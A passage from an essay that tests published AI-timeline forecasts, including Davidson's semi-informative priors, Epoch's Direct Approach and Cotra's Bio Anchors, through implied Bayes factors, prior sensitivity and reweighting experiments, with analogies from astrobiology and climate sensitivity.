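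Davidson also ran versions in which a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years or in the compute behind the largest AI system. The central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with compute, because both are growing so fast that a few years contain many trials. For his overall forecast, he gave these two versions and the original an initial weight of 30% each, gave the last 10% to AGI being impossible, and then adjusted the weights for the failure to develop AGI so far. The resulting forecast was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036.

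This baseline includes a small amount of evidence. Davidson noted that his "prior" is technically a posterior, since it already accounts for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020. He set the initial weights by intuition and sometimes used his sense of a reasonable answer to constrain the inputs. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* asked what justified calling Laplace's result too high, and calculated that ruling out AGI before 2028 would by itself lower it to about 10%, close to Davidson's own figure.

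### Implied Bayes factors

With a baseline, a tester can work backwards from a published forecast to the strength of evidence it would take to justify it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique of Karnofsky's summary of several forecasts, reads Bio Anchors as giving transformative AI an 18% chance by 2036 and an 80% chance by 2100. Against Davidson's 8%, the implied Bayes factor for arrival by 2036 is:

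(0.18 / 0.82) / (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 2.5

Evidence of that strength would move somebody from 50% to 71%, a modest shift for a long report about brains, genomes and chip prices. The same calculation gives a factor of 16 for arrival by 2100, so the evidence Cotra added would have to support arrival by 2100 much more strongly than arrival within the next decade and a half.

These factors are rough, mainly because the forecasts have different targets. AI could transform the economy before it could do every cognitive task, so transformative AI might arrive earlier than AGI. If Davidson's method had given 12% for transformative AI by 2036, the implied factor would fall to 1.6. AGI could also come first and take years to change the economy, in which case the true factor would be larger than 2.5.

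The range of defensible inputs matters at least as much. Cotra thought that anything from about 2% to 45% by 2036 might be defensible. Compared with Davidson's central estimate, those probabilities imply factors from about 0.2, which is evidence against early arrival, to more than 9. Cotra also didn't start from Davidson's distribution and update it. The calculation attributes every difference between the two reports to evidence, including differences that come from weights she set by judgment.

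Implied factors are still useful for seeing what people disagree about. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky defended his use of Davidson's report to rebut the idea that anyone forecasting transformative AI this century faces a giant burden of proof. Matthew Barnett, who critiqued Cotra's growth assumptions, agreed that the burden wasn't giant, but pointed out that a 20% chance by 2100 is consistent with arrival after 2100. We can measure the burden as the factor by which evidence must multiply the odds to reach an even chance. That factor is 4 from 20%, 19 from 5% (the bottom of Davidson's range for 2100), and less than 2 from 35% (the top).

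A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Barnett's critique described the disagreement in the same terms, writing that people who were confident of transformative AI before 2100 seemed to be updating by a factor of about 6, when about 2 better matched the strength of the evidence. Starting from Davidson's 20%, multiplying the odds by 6 gives 60%, and multiplying them by 2 gives 33%. The commenter argued for the lower factor because extrapolated trends are weak evidence, noting that forecasters around 1950 had extrapolated energy consumption in the same way and the trend broke. This is an argument about the likelihood, and settling it would require a record of how often such trends hold for as long as the forecasts need them to. The commenter's single example of a failed trend is not enough to choose between 2 and 6.

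### Counting the same evidence twice

All these calculations assume that the prior excludes the data used in the update. In practice, modelers have usually watched AI progress for years before they set a prior for a timeline model. If impressive language models have already led a modeler to favour low compute requirements, updating on those models' performance counts the same evidence twice.

Counting the same evidence twice can cause a large error. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 raises Davidson's 8% to 18%, and doing so again for the same evidence raises it to 35%. The before-and-after test would not detect the mistake, because it would show a prior of 18% and a posterior of 35%, which looks like a sizeable contribution from the data.

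The test can also mislead in the other direction. If a modeler puts all the relevant evidence into the prior and correctly doesn't use it again, the information gain will be zero even though the forecast is based on evidence.

Repeating an update is harmless if the likelihood is a hard truncation, because the first cut already removes everything the second would. Repeating a soft adjustment like Cotra's wrongly lowers the probability further. If she had already lowered her probability for a requirement of 10^25 because nobody had turned a run of that size into transformative AI, then halving it for the same reason would have been double counting.

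Davidson's isolated observer is meant to avoid this problem because the observer has never seen an AI system, but Davidson himself had. The commenter who defended Laplace's rule noted that the participants in the 1956 conference were "gloriously optimistic", so an actual forecaster that year might have chosen a first-trial probability far above 1/300. If hindsight about AI's slow progress makes 1/300 look more sensible than 1/2, then updating on 64 years of failure counts the same evidence twice. Davidson's defence is that he took his range from other technologies, whose histories do not depend on what happened in AI. This is a reasonable defence, but it is weaker where he adjusted the inputs to get a reasonable output.

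A modeler can reduce the risk by writing down the prior before collecting the data, or by listing which observations went into each input. For a model published years ago, a tester can similarly keep the original prior and update it only on later results.

### Early life on Earth

Astrobiologists faced a similar problem because they had only one case to learn from, life on Earth. Life appeared fairly soon after the planet became habitable, and many people inferred from this that life arises easily wherever conditions are right. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested the inference by changing the prior on the rate of abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. They found that the choice of prior had a "dominant influence" on the result. For plausible priors meant to express ignorance, life's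 early start was consistent with an arbitrarily low probability of abiogenesis.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Let r be the average number of times life would arise per billion years. Suppose that life did arise within the first a billion years, and that it had to arise within b billion years for intelligent observers to have evolved by now. Given that there are observers, the probability of the early start is:

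(1 − e^(−ra)) / (1 − e^(−rb))

This probability is close to one when r is very high and close to a/b when r is very low. If a is 0.5 and b is 2.5, the early start is at most five times as probable under a fast rate as under a slow one. Its probability is also the same, to several decimal places, whether life arises once in a trillion years or once in a thousand trillion. The likelihood is flat among very low rates, so the prior keeps its shape there, as it does above the frontier in a compute-based forecast.

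An earlier calculation by Lineweaver and Davis had reached a much more confident conclusion, that the probability of abiogenesis on an Earth-like planet is above 13% with 95% confidence. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objected that the calculation used a uniform prior on that probability. A uniform prior looks neutral, but it gives almost no weight to extremely small values and puts 87% of its weight above 13%. The evidence raised that figure to 95%, an implied Bayes factor of about 2.8.

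*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) later used a prior chosen to be as objective as possible and accounted for how late intelligence appeared. It favoured life being common by a factor of more than 3, provided that conditions like those on the early Earth occur and last elsewhere. This factor is close to the one implied by the earlier result. The large disagreement between Lineweaver and Davis and their critics was therefore mostly about the prior, and only slightly about how strongly an early start supports life being common.

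Spiegel and Turner also pointed out that finding a single case of life that arose independently of ours would be much stronger evidence than life's early start on Earth that abiogenesis is not extremely rare. The chance of finding such a case falls towards zero as the rate of abiogenesis does, so finding one would distinguish between low rates that fit the early start equally well.

### Uniform priors on climate sensitivity

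Climate scientists have argued for longer about priors that look neutral. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame et al., 2005) showed that estimates of it depend on which quantity the researcher treats as uniformly distributed beforehand, and recommended a uniform prior on the quantity being forecast. *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) argued in response that a uniform prior on sensitivity has unacceptable properties. With priors that Annan and Hargreaves considered reasonable, the upper 95% limit for sensitivity was close to 4°C and well below 6°C.

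The dispute arises because sensitivity is inversely related to what the observations constrain most directly, the extra heat that the Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, so a planet that radiates k extra watts per square metre per degree will eventually warm by 3.7/k degrees. For illustration, suppose that measurements give k as 1.2, with a bell-shaped error of 0.4. The probability that sensitivity exceeds 6°C then depends on the prior:

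| Prior | Chance that sensitivity exceeds 6°C |
|---|---|
| Uniform in k | 7% |
| Uniform in sensitivity from 0 to 10°C | 22% |
| Uniform in sensitivity from 0 to 20°C | 34% |

Every row uses the same measurements, which cannot quite exclude values of k near zero. Those values correspond to enormous warming, so each extension of the uniform prior's range adds probability to the tail. Before any measurement, the prior that runs to 20°C gives a 70% chance of more than 6°C. The measurements cut that chance by about half, to 34%, but a researcher who reported only the final figure would give the impression that the measurements were alarming.

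Timeline forecasters face the same choice of scale. In the invented forecast, the compute requirement is distributed uniformly over orders of magnitude, and after truncation there is a 75% chance of arrival within twelve years. If it were uniform in plain FLOP between the same limits of 10^26 and 10^42, nine tenths of the probability would lie in the top order of magnitude, and the chance of arrival within twelve years would be 0.01%. The logarithmic scale is much easier to defend when nobody knows even the rough size of the requirement. It is still a substantive assumption, and forecasters can hardly test it against the absence of transformative AI so far.

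## Epoch's Direct Approach under both tests

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the report behind Epoch's Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) plotted the requirement distribution before and after updating it on the absence of transformative AI, so a tester does not have to reconstruct the "before" distribution. Epoch then released an interactive version of the model, and other researchers changed its inputs to see how far the dates moved.

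### From prediction error to required compute

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its loss measures how badly it predicts on average. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a scaling law to the results. It is often called the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

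L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, which Barnett and Besiroglu treat as the inherent unpredictability of human text. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which shrinks as the model and its data grow.

The excess loss is also the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human text and the model's imitation of it, the measure behind information gain. It equals the evidence that an ideal judge would get from each token, on average, about whether a human or the AI wrote a passage. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 units of this evidence, so:

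tokens needed = 1.76 × slowdown / excess loss

The slowdown factor allows for imperfect judges. A factor of 50 means a trained human needs fifty times as much text as the ideal judge.

The forecaster also chooses how many tokens a human judge must need to tell the AI from a human expert before the AI counts as indistinguishable. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that an indistinguishable AI is also competent. An AI whose scientific papers pass this test could therefore do science, which Epoch considers a strong candidate for a transformative task. But an AI can be competent without being indistinguishable, as when a Go program beats every human while playing in a recognisably different style. The method therefore gives a soft upper bound on the requirement. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but wanted the report to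 state more clearly that its result is an upper bound and depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

If developers divide their compute between model size and data in the best way, DeepMind's exponents imply that the excess loss falls as compute to the power 0.154. Solving for compute gives:

required compute ∝ (threshold / slowdown)^6.5

Raising the threshold tenfold or cutting the slowdown factor to a tenth therefore raises the compute requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch's central values are a threshold of about 21,000 tokens and a slowdown of 53. With these values, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, so the excess loss must fall to about 0.0044 per token. Under the scaling law, that requires near 10^35 FLOP, more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the models DeepMind used to fit the law.

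### Measured and polled inputs

Only one of the three ingredients, the scaling law, comes from measurement. Epoch AI took the threshold from an internal poll, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The slowdown factor, which Epoch AI calls "perhaps the most subjective" parameter, also came from a poll, with a 10th percentile of 6.6 and a 90th of 433.

The threshold has some connection to data, because Epoch anchored it to the length of a scientific manuscript. An analysis of 120 million papers implies an average of about 5,600 tokens, and the central threshold is nearly four times that. Using the average length instead would lower the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, and the data on paper lengths can't show which choice is right.

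The two polled inputs alone give the requirement a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. Epoch also allowed for error in the scaling law, which by itself would give a standard deviation of about four. Variances add, so roughly three quarters of the total variance comes from the polled inputs, which are judgements, even though the formula came from an experiment.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a passage one word at a time and stop when they were 90% confident about whether a human or an AI wrote it. The researchers would compare the number of words revealed with the number an ideal judge would need. They also suggested checking the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where we already know how much compute AI needed. Even if the experiment measured the slowdown perfectly, uncertainty about the threshold would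 still leave a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

Sempere doubted that a single slowdown factor describes human judges well. Judges could correct for updating too slowly if they knew they were doing it, and judges might sometimes read evidence as pointing the wrong way. An AI might also write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake. The experiment could test some of this, since Barnett and Besiroglu designed it partly to check whether the slowdown is the same across different kinds of text.

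### The update on the absence of transformative AI

The polled inputs put some probability on compute requirements that developers had already passed by 2023, when the largest training run used around 10^25 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu rejected cutting the distribution off at that point, because the probability density would jump from zero to a positive value. They argued that most people who saw a 10^25 FLOP run fail would also lower their probability for slightly higher requirements. They said they had no principled method to make this adjustment and used a Poisson process, a standard model of events that arrive at random at some average rate.

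In this model, transformative AI could arrive at any time, and the rate of arrival rises with the compute in the largest training run. The requirement R sets the scale: when runs reach R, the expected rate is one arrival a year. For runs of F operations, the rate is:

arrivals per year = (F/R)^0.3

Epoch fixed the exponent at 0.3. It then entered three periods without transformative AI: eight years with runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. In a Poisson process, the probability of no arrivals is e raised to minus the expected number, so the likelihood of each requirement is:

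exp{−[8 × (10^17/R)^0.3 + 2 × (10^23/R)^0.3 + (10^25/R)^0.3]}

The table shows this likelihood for several requirements, and what it would have been with an exponent of 1.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Chance of no TAI so far, exponent 0.3 | Chance of no TAI so far, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 10^25 | 22% | 36% |
| 10^26 | 46% | 90% |
| 10^28 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 10^30 | 95% | over 99.9% |
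| 10^35 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The year at 10^25 supplies about 65% of the evidence, the two years at 10^23 supply 33%, and the eight years at 10^17 supply only 2%. An exponent of 0.3 cuts the probability of a 10^26 requirement by more than half relative to distant ones, while an exponent of 1 would have cut it by a tenth. Requirements this close to the frontier largely determine the chance of arrival within a few years. The exponent, which nobody measured, therefore matters for the near-term forecast, although Epoch AI says it only determines how smooth the update is.

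If the original distribution is approximated as a bell curve centred on 10^35 with a standard deviation of seven orders of magnitude, the update raises the median requirement by about one order of magnitude, to 10^36. The information gain is about 0.12 bits, and the contraction is about 0.3, mostly because the update removes the lower tail. The relative odds of requirements of 10^30 and 10^40 barely change.

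These estimates leave out the last step, in which Barnett and Besiroglu converted the updated rates back into a requirement distribution by taking the probability that transformative AI arrives within one year at each level of compute. This conversion widens the distribution even without new data. If the requirement R were known exactly, the conversion would still give a 22% chance that a hundredth of R is enough and only a 63% chance that R is enough. Some of the difference between the published curves may therefore come from the conversion.

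### The rescaling by 5/7

Epoch then made a second adjustment, because the method gives an upper bound and the forecast needs a central estimate. It moved every requirement closer to 10^25 on the logarithmic scale:

new exponent = 25 + 5/7 × (old exponent − 25)

The adjustment lowers a requirement of 10^32 to 10^30, and one of 10^39 to 10^35. Epoch AI justified lowering the requirement by saying that developers may find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than training large models to imitate people. It thought the bound was unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude, but it did not derive the fraction 5/7 from any observation.

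The rescaling moves the estimated median from 10^36 to about 10^33, three times as far as the update moved it and in the opposite direction. It also multiplies the standard deviation by 5/7, which gives a contraction of 0.49 without any data. A tester who compared only the first and last distributions would find a large contraction and a lower median, and might conclude that the absence of transformative AI had made the forecast earlier. The before-and-after test works on this model only if the tester stops before the rescaling.

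### Changing the polled inputs

Researchers at Convergence Analysis ran the other test on the interactive model when its median was 2033. *Now this is forecasting* reports that narrowing the slowdown factor's 80% interval from 6.6–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039. An extreme interval of 2–5, which assumes nearly ideal judges, moved it to 2076. Raising both ends of the threshold's interval tenfold moved it to 2057.

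The first two experiments changed the centre of the slowdown interval as well as its width, so they don't test width alone. The formula for required compute separates the two effects. This table gives the centre and standard deviation that the polled inputs imply, before the update and the rescaling.

| Setting | Change in central requirement (OOM) | Standard deviation (OOM) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
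| Default | 0 | 7.0 | 2033 |
| Slowdown 5–100 | +2.5 | 6.2 | 2039 |
| Slowdown 2–5 | +8.0 | 5.3 | 2076 |
| Threshold ten times higher | +6.5 | 7.0 | 2057 |

The later dates come from the change in the distribution's centre. Fixing the slowdown at its central value of 53 would test width alone and reduce the standard deviation to about 5.2. The update would then have a smaller lower tail to remove, so the median requirement would be about half an order of magnitude lower and the date slightly earlier. This agrees with the bell-curve example, where the median depended far more on the centre than on the width.

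Convergence Analysis also changed both inputs in the opposite direction and found only small shifts, with the earliest median they could produce being 2025. They attributed this to the update, which keeps most of the probability above 10^25 however low the polled inputs are. A median of 2033 could therefore move less than a decade earlier but many decades later.

The model's growth curves also contribute to the asymmetry, because the caps on spending and total algorithmic progress slow the growth of effective compute in later decades. In the experiments, the smallest increase in the requirement delayed the median by 2.4 years per order of magnitude, and the largest delayed it by 5.4 years per order of magnitude. The caps are also uncertain. Epoch's 80% interval for the largest share of world output that could be spent on a single training run is 0.0137% to 1.46%, a hundredfold range.

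The experimenters regarded none of their settings as wildly implausible. But the interval of 2–5 is hard to defend, because it excludes almost everything Epoch's staff considered likely. The shift to 2057 is better evidence for the weak form of the charge, because it comes from requiring only that an AI imitate scientists over ten times as much text.

### Correcting the scaling law

In April 2024, Epoch's own researchers tested the measured input by trying to replicate part of DeepMind's analysis. They could not get the original data, so they reconstructed the points from a published graph and refitted the formula. DeepMind's version of the formula fitted those points poorly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used about 20. DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 data points to get the precision it reported,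 and the researchers estimated that it had about 400.

Convergence Analysis put the new parameters into a Python notebook that implements another version of the forecast:

| Output of the notebook | DeepMind's parameters | Epoch's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement (FLOP) | 10^36 | 10^34 |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |

Epoch had left out five outlying points when it fitted the law. With those points included, the median moved to 2040.

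The modest correction had a large effect because the forecast extrapolates the scaling law so far. In the new fit, β rises from 0.28 to 0.37, and a tenfold increase in the threshold raises the required compute by 5.6 orders of magnitude instead of 6.5. The correction therefore lowers the central estimate of required compute and narrows the distribution, even though the poll answers stayed the same.

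This is strong evidence against the strong form of the charge, because a new analysis of real measurements moved the median by ten years while the judged inputs stayed the same. However, the notebook's dates are not a revision of the published forecast. *Now this is forecasting* says that its settings differ from the interactive model's, and that the differences probably include the polled inputs and how it generates the requirement. Its original median requirement of 10^36 is about what the update would give without the 5/7 rescaling, which may explain part of the gap between 2054 and 2033.

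### Other forecasters' growth inputs

Another replacement test used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of short-term predictions) and 80 experts from various fields. Some questions resembled the Direct Approach's inputs on spending and algorithmic progress. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, replaced those inputs with the participants' forecasts. She left the requirement inputs unchanged because the tournament had no comparable questions about them.

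| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress (OOM per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median date from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 from the model | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Forecasters' own chance by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

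Slower growth delayed the median by 29 years with the superforecasters' inputs and by 16 years with the experts'. Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The published date therefore depends heavily on trends that researchers can check. The superforecasters' spending figures already look too low. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million in 2022.

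Differences in growth forecasts cannot explain the rest of the disagreement. With the superforecasters' own growth forecasts as inputs, the model still produces a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave 3.75%. The odds differ by a factor of 29 for the superforecasters and about 10 for the experts. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters would very likely reject the model's assumptions.

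Part of the gap comes from definitions. The tournament defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, whereas the model only estimates the chance that somebody could train the AI. The forecasters gave higher chances to artificial general intelligence by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation, with superforecasters at 13% and experts at 25%. With those answers, the factors fall to about 8 and 6. The remaining difference must come largely from the requirement or from the assumption that enough compute would produce the AI.

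The forecasters' answers are an unreliable benchmark. Superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and experts gave 16% and 10%. If both answers refer to the same event, the probability by 2100 cannot be lower than the probability by 2070.

### From 2036 to 2029

Epoch's default inputs gave a median of 2036 in the tournament comparison. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, an earlier survey from Convergence Analysis, reports 2033, and the model's page now gives 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch's change log lists revisions without the median after each one, so readers can't tell from it how much each revision contributed to the seven-year shift from 2036 to 2029, though the direction of each effect is easier to work out.

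In July 2023 Epoch replaced a polled rate of algorithmic progress with a published one, which lowered the interval from 0.35–0.75 orders of magnitude a year to 0.21–0.65. This use of data should have made the forecast later. On the same day Epoch added the adjustment for the upper bound, which made the forecast earlier. Epoch logged that adjustment as an update on the requirement, although the 5/7 came from judgement. In August Epoch fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations, which could only have made the forecast later.

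Epoch made its largest change to the growth inputs in October 2023, when it raised its interval for annual growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%, more than doubling the rate in orders of magnitude. It also raised the interval for algorithmic progress to 0.244–0.775. Both spending intervals came from records of past training runs, but Epoch switched from the trend for the very largest runs to the trend for all significant runs in its dataset. Choosing between these measurements was a judgement, and a debatable one for a forecast about the largest run. Epoch AI reports that spending on large-scale runs grew by 26% to 151% a year between 2015 and 2022, which is almost entirely below the new interval.

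In January 2024 Epoch stopped presenting its dates on the assumption that transformative AI would arrive this century. This change could only lower the displayed probabilities, so the rescaling and the October growth inputs were the revisions that brought the forecast forward. The log shows no change to the polled threshold or slowdown factor, and the model's page still lists DeepMind's original exponents instead of the corrected ones.

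## Bio Anchors: judged requirements and measured growth

In Bio Anchors, three years before Epoch's Direct Approach, Cotra put most of her work into estimating how much compute transformative AI would require, and used simple trend lines for growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. Other forecasters have since changed her trends and the weights she gave to different estimates of the requirement, and researchers have measured how fast compute actually grew and algorithmic efficiency improved. These changes and measurements make it possible to compare how far the requirement and the growth trends each move the forecast date.

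### Six estimates of the requirement

Cotra took the human brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much. For a model that runs on F operations per second and has P parameters, her formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

The number of training examples is K × P^α, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long a model must act before its performance can be scored. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, but a model learning to run research projects might have to act for months first.

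Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A year is about 3 × 10^7 seconds, and the requirement is directly proportional to H, so uncertainty about H alone makes the requirement vary by more than seven orders of magnitude. She divided the range into short, medium and long horizons and added three estimates made by other methods.

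| Estimate | Basis | Approximate centre (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to adulthood, raised by three OOM | 10^27 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome, slow feedback | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 10^34.5 | 30% |
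| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | | 10% |

The medium-horizon centre here is the midpoint of the short- and long-horizon centres. Cotra set some of the weights by subtraction. She gave 10% to requirements above the evolution estimate and a combined 80% to the long-horizon estimate and those below it, which left 10% for evolution. The four estimates below long horizon totalled 65%, which left 15% for long horizon.

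To estimate what developers could afford, she forecast that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, double every two years for a while, and then level off at 1% of the output of the largest national economy. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

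### About 5% per order of magnitude

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and Cotra's husband, gave a much shorter explanation of these numbers. In his account, uncertainty about the horizon length produces about the same range of compute requirements as the span from a human lifetime to all of evolution. Anyone who spreads probability broadly over a range that wide ends up with about 5% per order of magnitude, whatever they think of the individual estimates.

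The published dates fit his account. The forecast probability rises by 40 percentage points between 2031 and 2052, or 1.9 points a year. Cotra's growth rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. At 5% per order of magnitude, that gives 2 points a year. The middle of the forecast therefore behaves like the uniform distribution in the width test, where the dates depend only on the ratio of the growth rate to the width.

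Christiano was defending the model against a misreading of figures from nostalgebraist, the blogger who had called it a wrapper for Moore's law. Nostalgebraist had varied how far computer hardware would improve. The model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with no improvement, 52% with some improvement, and 78% with Cotra's full forecast. A later critic misread the rise from 34% to 52% as the effect of a sixfold speedup, which would have made the model absurdly sensitive.

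The sixfold speedup came on top of another factor of 144, so the step covered a factor of 864, or almost three orders of magnitude. The step from 52% to 78% covered four more orders of magnitude. Both steps added about six percentage points per order of magnitude, close to what a broad spread over twenty orders of magnitude implies, and the critic corrected his post.

Hardware still matters a great deal to this forecast, since adding seven orders of magnitude of it more than doubles the chance by 2100. Christiano answered that seven orders of magnitude is an enormous range to be unsure about, and that the change affects the forecast for the next ten or twenty years much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, Nostalgebraist also noted that the 34% depended on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which she based largely on one paper about image classifiers.

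A spread of 5% per order of magnitude expresses nearly complete ignorance over the range. Christiano thought the most plausible criticism was that people could look at current AI systems and judge directly that transformative AI was not that far off. He thought the next most plausible was the opposite judgement, that it was probably not that close. No measurement in the report could settle which judgement was right.

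### Removing and reweighting the estimates

Alexander revisited the model in 2026 and reported on Astral Codex Ten that removing every estimate except the medium-horizon one barely changes the results, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out. Cotra gives 35% of the probability to the three estimates below the medium-horizon one and 35% to everything above it, so the median has to fall near the medium-horizon estimate.

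Removing the outer estimates therefore tests almost only the effect of the distribution's width, so the tails should move much more than the median. We can estimate roughly how much by treating each estimate as a bell curve centred as in the table, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and placing the "none of these" share above them all. This simplifies the shapes of Cotra's curves and leaves out her truncation.

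Two lopsided sets of weights are useful for comparison. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who published a revised version of the model in 2022, chose aggressive weights, with 40% on the short-horizon estimate and 16% on the lifetime one. The most pessimistic weights Cotra could see someone defending give only a one-third chance that the long-horizon estimate or a smaller one is enough, and a 25% chance that none of the six is.

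| Weights | Median requirement (FLOP) | Chance it is below 10^28 | Chance it is above 10^40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 10^35 | 7% | 21% |
| Medium horizon only | 10^34.5 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Hobbhahn's aggressive set | 10^32.6 | 17% | 15% |
| Pessimistic end of Cotra's range | 10^40.5 | 3% | 53% |

Keeping only the medium-horizon estimate lowers the median requirement by half an order of magnitude, equivalent to a little over a year of growth at Cotra's long-run rate. It also removes about four fifths of the chance of a very low requirement, nearly all of which came from the lifetime and short-horizon estimates. That second change matters to anyone concerned about the risk of transformative AI within ten years, even if the shift in the median seems small.

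The lopsided weights move the distribution's median across almost eight orders of magnitude. Alexander's finding is good evidence that the median date does not depend on including the stranger estimates. But because he removed probability equally from both sides, his finding is no evidence that the date is insensitive to the weights.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply, objects that absurd estimates should lower our trust in the process that produced them, even if they happen to cancel out. Its main target is the evolution estimate, more than 90% of which is computation by nematode worms. Cotra chose the weights that make the estimates cancel, so the cancellation can't confirm that 10^35 is right. But the worm computation is not evidence against the medium-horizon estimate, which depends on the brain comparison and the horizon length, so a critic of that estimate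 has to challenge those.

David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized a structural choice, which he called its "ecumenical" approach. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* pointed out that Bayesian reasoning offers another way to combine bell curves for the same quantity. It averages their centres, giving more weight to the narrower curves, and the result is narrower than any of them.

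Cotra treated her six estimates as rival hypotheses and added their distributions together, which keeps the full spread. If we treat them as six independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the combined estimate is centred near 10^34 with a standard deviation of only 1.2 orders of magnitude. The centre hardly moves, but nearly all the probability below 10^31 disappears. Cotra's choice is easier to defend because the estimates are far from independent. Four of the six use the same figure for how many operations the model performs per second.

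Alexander's 2022 review changed the weights and the growth inputs together, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He concluded that the changes did not do much, but some of them worked against each other. He assumed that prices would fall more slowly and algorithms would improve faster, and the faster algorithmic progress more than made up for the slower fall in prices. He also cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of Cotra's. A small net change after several simultaneous adjustments does not show that any one of them is unimportant.

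### Single values for growth

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett objected to Cotra's single-value growth inputs and kept his earlier range of 10 to 100 years. Cotra's published forecast already covers most of that range, since it reaches 10% probability 11 years after the report and puts 20% beyond 2100. If Barnett had spread his belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, his median would have been about 32 years from 2020, or 2052, which is also Cotra's median. If he had spread it evenly over the years themselves, his median would have been 55 years, and her report should have changed his view.

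The six bell curves can also test the reply that extra uncertainty about growth thickens the early tail. Let the frontier start at 10^23 in 2020, and compare growth of exactly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year with growth that is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6:

| | Growth of 0.4 | Growth of 0.2 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 5% | 6% |
| Chance within 30 years | 50% | 46% |
| Chance of waiting more than 60 years | 10% | 30% |

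The reply is right about the direction, but the late tail grows far more than the early one. The early chance rises only because the bell curves rise towards the middle, so fast growth adds more probability than slow growth removes. If every order of magnitude held 5% of the probability, the ten-year chance would not change.

Hobbhahn made the same criticism as Barnett, calling the model overconfident because its core variables were "static singular values". Barnett thought computing prices would fall more slowly than Cotra assumed, which made the date later. But Hobbhahn's best guess used faster algorithmic progress and a smaller model, which brought the median forward to 2036. It also reduced the gap between the 10% and 75% points from about 53 years to 27, because faster growth covers the same range of requirements in fewer years. His revision was therefore narrower than the model he had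 called overconfident, and he said this was one reason his personal forecast was more spread out.

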